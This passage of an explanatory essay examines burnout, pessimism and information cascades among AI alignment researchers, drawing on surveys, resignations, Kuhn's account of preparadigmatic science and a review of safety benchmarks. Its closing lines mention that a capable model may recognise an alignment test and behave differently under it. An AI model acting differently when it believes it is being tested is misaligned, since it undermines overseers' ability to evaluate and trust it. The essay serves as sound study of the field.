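The pivot penalty is an average over mostly stable fields. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) studied machine learning, a field that changed quickly. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet recognised images far better than earlier programs, and deep learning soon displaced many older methods. They followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, in the ten years before 2013. They scored persistence from 0 to 100 by how closely a person's papers in a given year resembled that person's earlier ones.

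Before 2013, persistence had no clear relation to a paper's citation rank. From then on, 10 more points of persistence was associated with a rank about 2 percentile points lower among papers from the same conference and year, but also with about 0.3 more papers a year. Staying put would therefore have seemed to be working if a researcher counted papers, but not if they looked at citations. People who had been successful or belonged to established teams were slower to adapt.

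This is consistent with Hill and colleagues' findings. A machine-learning researcher who took up neural networks might still cite mostly the same literature and publish at the same conferences, so the change could register as a small pivot on their measure. Changing methods within a field may benefit researchers even when leaving the field does not.

Survivorship bias limits this study too. The study can measure persistence only for researchers with a paper in the current year and an earlier one to compare it with, and only about half of the 5,359 researchers appear in the main analysis of citations. Bao and colleagues report that their conclusions hold up in checks for survivorship bias. But they measure outcomes only at leading conferences, so a researcher who moved to another field and did well there would not count as a success.

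Alignment is more like machine learning around 2013 than like the established fields that NIH funds, because new AI models can quickly make a method obsolete or give it new uses. Bao and colleagues also argue that conferences reward new approaches sooner than funding agencies do. A researcher in such a field may have a paper accepted and a grant refused for the same idea, and neither would be strong evidence of whether the idea is sound.

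### Citations and solved problems

Most of these studies measure success by grants or citations. Wang and colleagues also checked whether papers were connected to medical practice. Over ten years, 4.8% of the near misses' papers reported clinical trials, compared with 3.2% of the narrow winners' papers. A clinical trial is closer to a practical result than a citation is, but it can also show that a treatment doesn't work.

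A hit rate is even weaker evidence of whether a field is solving its problem. Hits are by definition the most cited 5% of papers in a field and year, so a field that made no progress would still produce them. Specialists in a mature field largely agree on the problems and can often recognise a partial solution, but researchers in a preparadigmatic field may cite one another's work for years on the basis of an assumption that later proves false. Alignment has no agreed measure of success to check such work against.

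Low esteem can be just as misleading. According to Bao and colleagues, mainstream machine-learning researchers before 2012 widely regarded deep neural networks as computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. A neural-network researcher who judged the approach by its standing with colleagues might have given up shortly before it succeeded. But people remember this case because the approach worked, and few tell the stories of researchers who stuck with unpopular methods that failed. To learn how often unpopular approaches succeed, one would need a list made before anyone knew the results.

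## How pessimism spreads among colleagues

Researchers can't repeat every experiment in their field, so they have to rely to some extent on one another's judgment, even though colleagues can be wrong about an approach for years. How much weight they should give a colleague's pessimism depends on how it reaches them.

A researcher can become pessimistic by catching a colleague's low mood, without learning anything about the work. They can also adopt a colleague's conclusion, for instance that an agenda is a dead end, without knowing the reasons for it. Or they can learn what the colleague has seen, such as a failed replication, and work out what it implies. Only the evidence is a reason to change one's mind. A conclusion without its reasons counts only to the extent that it suggests the colleague has evidence the researcher lacks, and a mood by itself counts for almost nothing.

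### Five pessimistic colleagues

Suppose a researcher thinks it 40% likely that an agenda is futile, and then five colleagues say that it is. If each colleague has run a separate experiment and found a result that is twice as likely if the agenda is futile as if it isn't, the researcher should double the odds five times, from 0.67 to 21.3, which raises the probability to about 96%. If all five are repeating one post they read last week, and the post is as strong as evidence as one of those experiments, the odds should double only once, which raises the probability to 57%. If the five have merely had a bad month together, the probability should stay near 40%.

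All five colleagues may sound equally sure in each case, and they may have forgotten where they picked up the view. Many real cases fall in between. If three colleagues rely on the post and two on the same failed experiment, there are two sources and the probability is 73%. A colleague who has gone through the post's argument and found no mistake also adds some evidence, because they might have found a mistake if there were one.

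People often misjudge how many independent sources they have. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann gave participants reports that partly drew on the same information, and many treated the reports as independent.

Results that colleagues haven't shared also matter. Suppose five other people on the team each have a separate encouraging result that is half as likely if the agenda is futile as if it isn't, and haven't mentioned it because nobody asked. Their results cancel out the five discouraging ones, so a researcher who heard from all ten people would still be at 40%.

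### Information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a simple model to show that copying can mislead a group even when every member reasons correctly. In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and so stop adding evidence of their own. The model has people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has one private piece of evidence that points the right way with probability p, and can see what everyone before them chose, but not why.

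Let the choice be whether to work on an agenda, and let p be 70%. The first researcher has only her own evidence and follows it, so the others can infer what it was. Suppose she turns the agenda down. If the second researcher's evidence is also discouraging, he turns it down too. If it is encouraging, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he also turns it down. The likelihood ratio of two refusals, in favour of the agenda being bad, is

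p(1 + p) / ((1 − p)(2 − p))

which is about 3.1. Encouraging evidence of the third researcher's own would be only 2.3 times as likely if the agenda were good, too little to outweigh the refusals. She therefore turns the agenda down whatever her evidence, and her choice reveals nothing about it. The fourth researcher is then in the same position as the third, and so is everybody after that.

A hundred refusals in a row therefore provide no more evidence than the first two. They should make an observer about 75% confident that the agenda is bad, but someone who mistakes them for a hundred separate judgments will be practically certain.

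If the agenda is good, the first two people start a cascade against it 19.5% of the time and a cascade in its favour 59.5% of the time. Otherwise they make opposite choices, and the next two people start afresh. In the long run, the group settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a group whose members can see each other's evidence. In that group, even people who choose against their own evidence add it to the common pool, so a long enough run of contrary evidence changes people's choices. If 21 researchers pooled their evidence this way, most of it would point in the wrong direction less than 3% of the time.

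A cascade rests on little evidence, so it also breaks easily. In this example, one encouraging public result, no more reliable than a single person's private evidence, would make the next researcher go by her own evidence again. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of thirty years of such models, notes that watching others can pool information efficiently, but that a cascade blocks learning completely.

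Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory in 1997. A die roll selected one of two urns, one with two light balls and a dark one, the other with two dark balls and a light one. Six students each privately saw one ball from the selected urn. They then announced in turn which urn they thought it was, and earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses were lopsided enough to produce one, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

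Later experiments with longer queues found that cascades often collapse and form again, and that when they change direction, they usually switch from the wrong answer to the right one. People are also more stubborn than in the model. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments in 2010 and found that when participants would have done better to follow the others against their own evidence, most of the time they didn't. Stubborn participants earn less, but they help the group because their choices keep revealing what they know. But a researcher's private evidence about an agenda is much vaguer than a coloured ball, and may be easier to set aside.

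The model fits alignment research best where people can see a colleague's choice but not the reasons for it. They notice when somebody leaves an agenda, for example, but may not know whether the cause was a better salary or an expired visa. Bikhchandani et al. give a similar example from publishing, where a referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a paper has some reason to lean towards rejection too, even if the earlier referees were unsure. Enthusiasm can also cascade, so the twentieth student's decision to take up a fashionable method may add no evidence that it works.

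### Moods in groups

A cascade starts from evidence, but a mood can spread between people who have exchanged none. Barsade (2002), in *Ripple Effect*, put 94 business students into 29 small groups and asked each group to act as a committee dividing up bonus money. Each group also included a drama student whom the others took for an ordinary participant. Depending on the group, he acted cheerful, calmly warm, irritable or depressed. He gave the same opening speech, word for word, in every group and kept the content of his other remarks as constant as he could, so mainly his manner differed between groups.

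The students rated their mood from 1 to 9 before the exercise, and afterwards rated how they had felt during its second half. Their mood rose by an average of 0.41 points in groups with a pleasant actor and fell by 0.26 in groups with an unpleasant one. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for half an hour with a near-stranger. Observers who watched videos of the students, without seeing the actor, also noticed the difference. Barsade had expected unpleasant moods to spread more than pleasant ones but found no sign of this, although 29 groups are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

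Students whose mood improved also rated their own performance more highly (r = 0.43). The change in a student's mood was only weakly related to how the rest of the group rated that student's contribution (r = 0.17). The first correlation may arise partly because thinking they were doing well improved students' moods. If mood did affect how students rated themselves, a researcher could leave a gloomy meeting thinking less of their own work even if nobody had criticized it.

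In 2014 Adam Kramer and colleagues reported a far smaller effect in a far larger experiment, on 689,003 Facebook users. For a week, the company hid some of the positive or negative posts that some of these users' friends had written. Users who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, but the difference was only about one word in a thousand (d = 0.02). With an effect of that size, if you compared a random user from this group with a random user whose feed was unaltered, the second would use more positive words about 51 times in 100. Counting words is also a crude way to measure mood, since people can match their friends' tone without feeling any different.

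The Facebook result doesn't contradict Barsade, because a team that shares an office is a much stronger influence than a slightly altered news feed. It suggests that a week of somewhat gloomier posts will have little effect on the average reader. Neither experiment measured whether people changed their minds about anything outside themselves.

### Burnout among co-workers

Burnout lasts longer than a mood and includes doubts about the value of one's work, so it would matter more if it spread among colleagues. The best-known studies are by the Dutch psychologist Arnold Bakker and colleagues, who in 2005 reported a survey of 1,849 nurses in 80 intensive care units in twelve European countries. Nurses who saw more burnout among their colleagues had more of it themselves, even after the researchers allowed for workload and other known strains.

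That was a single survey, so it cannot show who burned out first. Studies of this kind also rely on a question like "How many of your colleagues do you think are burned out?", and exhausted, cynical people may see burnout in colleagues who aren't burned out.

*Understanding Burnout Crossover Contagion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 publications on the subject, of which 11 followed people over time and one was an experiment. In one study it cites, supervisors' exhaustion predicted later exhaustion among the counsellors they supervised, provided the two were often in contact. A study of workplace networks found stronger signs of contagion between people with closer and more frequent ties, but the results differed between the dimensions of burnout. In the experiment, exposure to a burned-out colleague made people more cynical and less confident of their own effectiveness, and the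 effect on cynicism was stronger when the colleague was of similar rank. The experiment is the most direct evidence that a researcher could pick up from a colleague the belief that their own contribution makes no difference.

Burnout spreads partly through changes in the job itself. Wang and colleagues describe research in which burned-out leaders gave their staff less autonomy, support and feedback, after which the staff burned out too. A researcher under such a leader may be right to expect less from the project, because its management has got worse.

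The review also found that the link between colleagues' burnout and one's own is stronger where people often discuss problems at work. An alignment team learns about failed experiments in the same conversations, so a team that stopped complaining to limit burnout might also stop passing on evidence.

### When similarity is not contagion

Colleagues can become pessimistic together without influencing one another, because they have the same manager, the same deadlines and often the same disappointing results. *Burnout*, a 2022 review, presents the contagion theory partly by pointing out that people who work together share situations and so experience collective emotions. But a shared situation would produce the same pattern even if the colleagues never interacted. Wang and colleagues call for studies that measure these shared conditions and follow linked pairs of people over time.

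People also choose who they spend time with. If researchers who doubt the field prefer to eat lunch with other doubters, a survey will show that doubters have doubting friends, even if nobody changed anybody's mind.

Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher showed in 2008 that the resulting patterns can be misleading. They took statistical methods that other researchers had used to find contagion in social networks and applied them to teenagers' acne, headaches and height. All three appeared to spread between friends. The effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant once Cohen-Cole and Fletcher accounted for the surroundings that friends shared.

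Daniel Eisenberg and colleagues (2013) studied college students whose university had assigned their roommates at random, so similar students could not have chosen to live together. They found no significant contagion of mental health overall, modest evidence for anxiety and depression, and none for happiness. Roommates who started out with similar mental health also grew closer, a tendency that can be mistaken for contagion when people choose their company. Colleagues may influence each other more than roommates do, because they share a project. Still, most burnout studies do not use random assignment, so they probably overstate how much burnout spreads from person to person.

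### Agreement within the alignment community

The same difficulties came up in the replies to *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a post from late 2022 that attributes part of the community's burnout to constant hints that people are not good enough. One reader asked whether a broken community was likely to be broken in just the way that leads to a correct belief in doom. Another replied that many machine-learning experts also worry about AI, and cited surveys. A third asked how many of those experts had formed their views "downstream" of the same community, because such views would not be independent evidence.

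The first reader accepted that many had, but added that beliefs also affect careers. People who think the risk is high go into safety, and people who think it is low go into building more capable systems, so people in each group will find that most of their colleagues agree with them. This argument was about how dangerous AI is, but it applies equally to whether alignment work is futile. People who conclude that the work is hopeless tend to leave, so the remaining staff look more confident than the whole group of people who have tried it.

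Judgments about individuals can spread in the same way. One person who replied had studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for nearly seven months when, in 2015, a senior member of the community said they were probably not clever enough for alignment. Other senior people encouraged the newcomer to continue, and in 2017 the first one admitted having been wrong. If the others had deferred to that opinion instead of forming their own, one person's guess would have sounded to the newcomer like a consensus.

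### Choosing hopeful company

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* advises readers to seek out hopeful company, on the grounds that people form beliefs socially and will find it very hard to feel hope around hopeless people. It suggests adding hopeful friends rather than dropping gloomy ones, and perhaps asking the gloomy ones to talk less about their hopelessness until the reader has recovered some hope.

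Seeking out hopeful colleagues may well help if mood spreads as it did in Barsade's groups, but gloomy colleagues sometimes have evidence. In the earlier example, ten colleagues have separate results, five discouraging and five encouraging, and a researcher starts with a 40% estimate that the agenda is futile. Listening only to the hopeful five lowers that estimate to 2%, whereas hearing all ten would leave it at 40%. Choosing company by mood biases the belief as badly as happening to sit among pessimists does, and the researcher may notice it less because they feel better.

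*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* also recommends biographies of people who persevered against great odds and won. These may be good for morale, but they are poor evidence about the odds because publishers publish few biographies of people who persevered and lost. The career records of successful scientists have the same survivorship bias.

A researcher can keep some of the benefit of talking to gloomy colleagues without the bias by asking for their results but socializing with other people. This is difficult in a small field, where a researcher's friends are often also their main sources of evidence.

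### "Here's the exit"

*Here's the exit*, a late 2022 post by the longtime LessWrong writer Valentine, treats fixation on doom as a bodily habit. Valentine had gone through severe depression during his own years of preoccupation with AI risk. In his account, people carry an older pain or fear that they find unbearable, and thinking hard about the end of the world distracts them from it. The distraction brings relief but doesn't remove the cause, so they need more of it, as with a drug. He thinks their alarm then alarms the people around them.

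His test is whether a person's heart races over a threat that no action in the next few minutes could affect. If it does, he says, their physical reaction doesn't fit the situation, whether or not the argument about AI is sound. He recommends noticing when the thoughts return and pausing to feel one's breath and feet, gently and a little at a time. He says repeatedly that AI risk may be real, but claims that people cannot do much about it until they have broken the habit.

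Many readers recognised themselves in the post. One wished they had read it in 2018, when they were "spiraling really badly". Another had used brooding on AI strategy as an escape, and believed that stopping had been a key step towards making progress on the problem. Others said that the post did not describe them and that they still expected AI to wipe out humanity.

Several critics objected that the post generalized from one man's experience to everybody. One wrote that it would have been valuable if it had said that some people's terror comes from elsewhere. Critics also disliked that it explained away disagreement in advance, since any reader's objection could be treated as a symptom of the addiction. The same argument could be used equally well to dismiss any strong concern, including a correct one.

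In another reply, a commenter disputed the order of the steps. They argued that people have probably done most of history's important work while still sorting out their fears, and that believing "I must heal before I can do anything" can paralyse a person as thoroughly as doom can. Valentine answered that he wasn't asking for complete healing, but he thought there was basically no point in working on AI risk without dissolving this particular pattern, or at least learning to see it and stop it.

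One reader tested the physical criterion with a puzzle. A prisoner behind a door with a five-digit lock will die of thirst in a few days. Trying every combination at one per second takes nearly 28 hours, so no single minute is decisive, yet the prisoner is right to hurry. Another reader replied that the prisoner needs steady effort, and that a pounding heart would only hinder that. Both points seem right. Panic is a poor guide to what to do, but feeling it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary or that the work is futile.

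Readers who replied also described a social reward for pessimism. One had watched friends compete to be the most worried whenever a new model came out, and the most worried person looked the most perceptive. Another had felt that their place in the community depended on worrying, and could stop only after becoming more secure in other ways. People in that position may state gloomier views than they hold, much as others overstate their hopes to funders. The same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, publicly declared its prospects close to hopeless, which gave people a prominent opinion to match or exceed.

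Somebody suggested an experiment in which two groups would work on the same research problem, one feeling doomed and the other calm. This could show whether fear makes people worse at research, but not whether the research has any chance of succeeding, because a calm team can also spend ten years on a method that will never work.

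## Surveys and reports of strain among AI safety workers

Forum posts show that some people in AI safety feel exhausted or hopeless, but not how many. Surveys give rough figures for strain, and separate surveys cover researchers' expectations of the field.

### Burnout and hopelessness in a 2026 survey

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in June 2026, Spencer Greenberg described his team's survey of people who work on AI safety, other threats to humanity's survival, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and Rodriguez, the interviewer, gives a total of about 80. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Respondents picked the psychological challenges they faced from a list, and the median number was six.

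| Challenge | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |

In addition, 52% thought such challenges at least moderately harmed their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Greenberg links the thoughts of leaving to the strain, so the 45% figure is mostly evidence of how hard the work is on people. It doesn't show that 45% doubted the work would succeed.

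The essay *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* claimed that burnout in this field usually comes from a lack of hope. The survey gives some reason to doubt that. Even if everyone who reported hopelessness or depression also reported burnout, about half of the burned-out respondents would have reported neither hopelessness nor depression. The most common complaint was trouble switching off. But many respondents worked on causes other than AI safety, and Greenberg notes that people use "burnout" for anything from lost motivation to being too stressed to function.

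Another reason the hopelessness figure is hard to interpret is that the option combined hopelessness with depression and didn't specify what people felt hopeless about, which could be their research, their career or the world. One respondent explained that because the need is unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". That can feel like futility even to someone whose project is going well.

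Clearer Thinking, the organisation Greenberg runs, posted an open call for what appears to be the same survey on the Effective Altruism Forum. It invited current and former workers to answer anonymously and told them the survey was about psychological challenges, so people who had such challenges probably had more reason to respond. If burned-out people were twice as likely to answer as others, a true burnout rate of 42% would show up as 59%. Even with a random sample of 80, the 95% confidence interval for a 59% result would run from about 48% to 70%.

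### Frightening subject or insecure work

Readers of a post summarising the results on the same forum disagreed about the cause. One commenter asked a chatbot for comparable figures on early-career academics, and its answer showed similar levels of distress. The commenter suspected that AI safety had become an ordinary high-pressure workplace, with long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers. People in the field might prefer to blame the importance of their work because that is more flattering.

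Some of the chatbot's figures match published results, but they don't all measure the same thing. In a 2020 survey by the journal *Nature*, 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns, which is reasonably close to the question behind the 45%. The chatbot also compared the 29% who reported hopelessness or depression with a 2021 meta-analysis by Emily Satinsky and colleagues, who estimated that 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% of anxiety. However, Greenberg found that very few of his respondents appeared to have either disorder at a clinical level, so the PhD students may be worse off on a like-for-like measure. Another of the chatbot's sources was a study of just 62 psychology students at one Canadian university.

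A second commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the similarity to academia, arguing that academia has poor pay, too many PhDs and little job security, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If AI safety workers are just as distressed, something else must be adding to the strain, such as thinking about possible catastrophe every day.

The first commenter replied that jobs in AI safety are less secure than the funding suggests. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many of them lasting only a few months. In a dataset of 647 former fellows, 21.5% had done more than one fellowship. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has accepted 4–7% more recently. MATS followed up one group of 18 people five months after their extended fellowships. Six were doing independent research,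 four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed.

These figures undermine the claim that AI safety lacks academia's job insecurity, but they don't show that insecurity causes the distress. Others in the field think the moral stakes make it harder to stop working, so people can burn out without working unusually long hours. Comparing people who work on similar problems in permanent posts and on short fellowships would help tell these explanations apart.

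A 2024 survey in Australia and New Zealand lends some support to the ordinary explanation. It followed interviews with 35 people and had 37 respondents, of whom 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. On a scale from 0 to 5, respondents rated a shortage of well-paid local jobs as their largest obstacle (3.11), followed by a lack of mentorship (3.03). Two-thirds felt lonely or disconnected "sometimes" or "often", and 83% at least sometimes experienced negative emotions such as self-doubt and fear of failure. But the survey was designed to study career barriers, so its list of obstacles did not include fear of catastrophe or doubt that alignment is possible.

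In the regional survey, people in technical work rated a lack of good feedback as an obstacle at 2.50, about twice the rating from people in governance (1.23). One group had 21 people and the other had 13, so the gap may be partly chance. Still, a technical researcher without mentors or feedback has more reason to feel discouraged and less evidence about whether the discouragement is warranted.

Insecure work and a frightening subject are not evidence about whether a research agenda is sound. Somebody whose third fellowship is about to run out may feel that everything is going nowhere and wrongly conclude that their method is failing, when the feeling comes from their contract.

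### What researchers expect of the field

In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, mostly recruited through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that they generally did not believe current research was on track to solve alignment before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The most common answer was "somewhat disagree". The researchers also doubted that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

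This pessimism was about the field as a whole and did not amount to a belief that the work was futile. The same researchers were more hopeful that the field would make significant progress before AGI, and one can expect significant progress and still think it will fall short of a solution. Doubting how well the field covers the possible approaches can even be a reason to start a new agenda.

Respondents also predicted how the others would answer. They correctly predicted which research directions their colleagues favoured, such as interpretability and testing models for dangerous behaviour. But they underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about significant progress, and wrongly thought that most of the others expected AGI within five years.

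A researcher who adopts the field's apparent pessimism may therefore be adopting a view that few colleagues hold. However, respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, and AE Studio could compare those predictions only with the views of people who answered the survey. If hopeful researchers were more willing to respond, the predictions may have been more accurate than they appeared.

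One reader who started the survey but abandoned it suspected that the respondents were junior and only loosely involved in alignment. The company replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding and about 75% had worked on alignment for more than a year. In another 2024 result, people who led alignment organisations scored as markedly more optimistic by temperament than other respondents. The people who decide whether to continue an agenda may thus often be those least inclined to doubt it, although an optimistic temperament is not the same as confidence in a method.

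Newer figures come from February 2026, when 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting on existential risk, gave estimates for publication. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%, so the typical respondent saw a grave danger but thought humanity would more likely than not avoid it. The median respondent also gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

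When attendees chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14. Attendees were not asked for reasons, so the result could reflect a loss of faith in the research, but it could equally reflect a belief that the research was going well, already had enough money, or was less neglected than policy. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. One would expect the opposite if short timelines had persuaded people that nothing could work in time, though not all of this spending would necessarily go to research.

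A critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of views, and had circulated essays promoting some of the priorities that ranked highest. An organiser answered that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the essays. Either way, 59 invited people can't represent the whole field.

Individual outlooks have also changed greatly. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even if alignment made no further progress, from 40–50% to 5–8%. Anybody who still judges the field's mood by what it was in 2024 may overestimate or underestimate its pessimism. In July, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) began another comparison in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, polling the public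 forum on questions that a panel of 14 alignment researchers had already answered. They observed that people had very different intuitions about where the community stood.

### Sick leave and resignations

On 22 September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on strain at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Several employees had taken leave or sought counselling for mental health reasons, according to a South Korean newspaper article about the report, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?") (이, 2026). Four people familiar with the matter pointed to intense testing before model releases and to how quickly the technology was spreading and improving.

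Both sides of the forum dispute could cite this account, since it lists both a heavy workload and an alarming subject as causes of distress. It doesn't give the share of staff affected. Neither cause implies that the testing was useless, and a tester may be distressed because the tests work and the results are worrying.

Two weeks earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press that he left because he believed the companies were not acting responsibly. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quotes him as writing that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of public attention that followed.

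Coxon told the BBC that there was "a strong chance" humanity would end if AI companies failed to slow down soon, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). That warning makes sense only if slowing down could still help. His resignation is therefore poor evidence that alignment research is futile or that insiders have given up on it.

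He also said the staff still there were frightened. A former colleague would know this better than an outsider, but the 2024 survey is a reason for some caution about reports of what other researchers think. Fear also differs from hopelessness, because a frightened person may work harder.

Zarkesh left Anthropic partly over doubts about the company's effect on the world, and Garriga-Alonso quit out of optimism about current methods. Neither they nor Coxon left because they had concluded alignment research could not work. However, three public cases are weak evidence about people who leave quietly, and someone who has lost hope may have less reason to write a resignation letter.

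A company's conduct can make safety research futile. If a lab releases its next model before its safety team can finish testing a method, the work may not help in time even though the method is sound. A researcher who resigns for this reason has evidence about the lab's schedule. If they would resume the same project at an organisation that agreed to wait for the results, their objection is to the employer or the deadline. Otherwise, they presumably doubt the project itself, and should be able to say why.

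### Exhaustion and pessimism in the same people

A survey can show whether exhaustion causes pessimism about research, or the reverse, only if it measures both in the same people more than once. None of the surveys above did this. Greenberg's measured burnout and hopelessness only once, the regional survey covered emotions but not alignment's prospects, and the summit survey covered prospects but not exhaustion.

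AE Studio came closest, because it measured personality and opinions about alignment in the same people. A statistical model predicted researchers' positions on alignment questions from their personality and moral values better than chance. This suggests that personality is related to what people believe about the work, but it can't show which influences the other. A lasting trait such as neuroticism is also different from being worn out after a bad year.

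A more useful survey would ask alignment researchers every few months how exhausted they are and how likely they think their agenda is to succeed, and would record any research results since the last round. If exhaustion tended to rise first and estimates fell later without bad results, demoralization would be the more likely explanation. If failed experiments came first, the pessimism would at least have started from evidence. The survey would need about 80 people to detect a correlation of 0.3 four times in five, and about 190 to detect a correlation of 0.2 as often. To avoid survivorship bias, the organisers would also have to keep contacting people who left the field.

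## How progress in alignment research is measured

A survey comparing researchers' hopes with their results would need a way to score the results, and alignment researchers have not agreed on one. Someone who sees no progress may therefore be right, or may be using a measure that could not detect progress.

### Science before a paradigm

The idea of a preparadigmatic field comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm here is an achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that a community accepts as a model for further work. Researchers learn from it which problems are worth solving and roughly how to approach them. They can stop arguing about foundations and can all recognize when someone has solved a problem.

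In the book's second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn describes the study of light before Newton. One school held that light was particles given off by objects, another that it was a change in the medium between object and eye, and a third that the eye gave something off. The schools shared no methods or list of phenomena that a theory had to explain, so each writer rebuilt the subject from the beginning. Without a paradigm, people also can't tell which facts matter. Early writers on electricity rarely mentioned that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because that looked like a mechanical effect. Later researchers recognised it as electrical repulsion.

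These schools did make progress, since Newton drew on their concepts and techniques, but it was hard to see at the time. Some electrical researchers of the early eighteenth century thought electricity was a fluid. Their theory could barely explain the known cases of attraction and repulsion, so anyone judging theories by the number of effects they explained would have rated it poorly. But it gave several of these researchers the idea of bottling the fluid, which led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar then did much to persuade the field to accept his version of the theory.

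Kuhn writes that before a paradigm, "evidence of progress, except within schools, is very hard to find". Members of a school share its premises, so successful work looks like progress to them, while a rival who rejects those premises sees none. An enthusiast inside an alignment agenda and a pessimist outside it can therefore read the same papers and disagree about whether they achieved anything. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a similar problem in AI as a whole. Researchers had no shared concept of intelligence, so they often judged progress by standards internal to their own research programs, and the meaning of "intelligence" shifted as machines mastered the old tasks.

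Alignment fits Kuhn's description in that its researchers disagree about what the problem is, as the three competing ideals of Jha and colleagues show. Unlike people who studied light, alignment researchers also cannot study the systems that matter most, because those systems do not exist yet. They work on today's models and have to guess which findings will carry over to more capable ones.

Kuhn gives another reason to expect slow progress. Scientists in mature fields can choose problems they have good reason to think they can solve, while engineers and many doctors have to work on urgent problems whether or not the tools exist. Most alignment researchers are closer to the engineers and doctors, because they chose their problem for its urgency.

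Some critics within the field think the comparison with the early sciences Kuhn described is overused. Researchers trying to build a safe, highly capable AI agree more about their goal than physicists had to, so a large engineering project like Apollo may be a better model. Parts of alignment also have experiments that other teams can repeat. And Kuhn's main examples are fields that did become sciences, so they can't show how often a confused field stays confused. He left open which parts of social science have acquired a paradigm.

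Kuhn also revised his account in a 1969 postscript, where he said that early schools have paradigms too, but not the kind that "guarantees that the truly clever practitioner will succeed". Alignment offers no such guarantee, so a researcher whose projects keep failing has less reason to conclude that they are not clever enough than they would in a field that does.

### Benchmarks

The most common measure is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks. Only 38% ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard. In 68%, each test ends after the model responds to a single message, so failures that develop over a long task can't show up.

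Yu and colleagues also found that 81% of these benchmarks test only predefined, known risks, and just two of the 210 search for wholly unforeseen ones. A team that learned to prevent an unlisted kind of failure would get no credit on tests of known risks. Another team could score well by training its model to handle the listed cases, while leaving every other weakness in place.

Even an accurate score may be a poor measure of harm. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to events in the world. They suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and those involving hate or toxicity (95.1%). But in a large sample of real conversations, requests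 involving hate or toxicity were almost three times as common. Their estimated exposure was therefore about six times as high, at 69 unrefused requests per million compared with about 11 for self-harm.

Random noise can hide small improvements. Suppose a new method cuts a model's true failure rate from 10% to 7%. On a benchmark of 200 prompts, the improved model should fail six fewer times, but if failures occur at random, chance typically shifts that gap by five or six. About one time in six, the improved model will score no better than the old one. Noise can also make a useless method look good. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of benchmarks use fixed, predefined data, and they warn that without a record of the sources of randomness, readers can hardly tell improvement from noise.

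The review's counts come from coding the benchmarks by hand, and it presents the exact numbers as indicative. It also covers AI safety in a broad sense, including bias and offensive content, so its figures only approximately describe the tests that alignment researchers rely on.

### Tests that the model recognises

Alignment researchers often use behavioural tests that put a model in an invented situation where it has a reason to misbehave. These tests come closer to what researchers worry about than a list of offensive prompts does, but a capable model may recognise the situation as a test.

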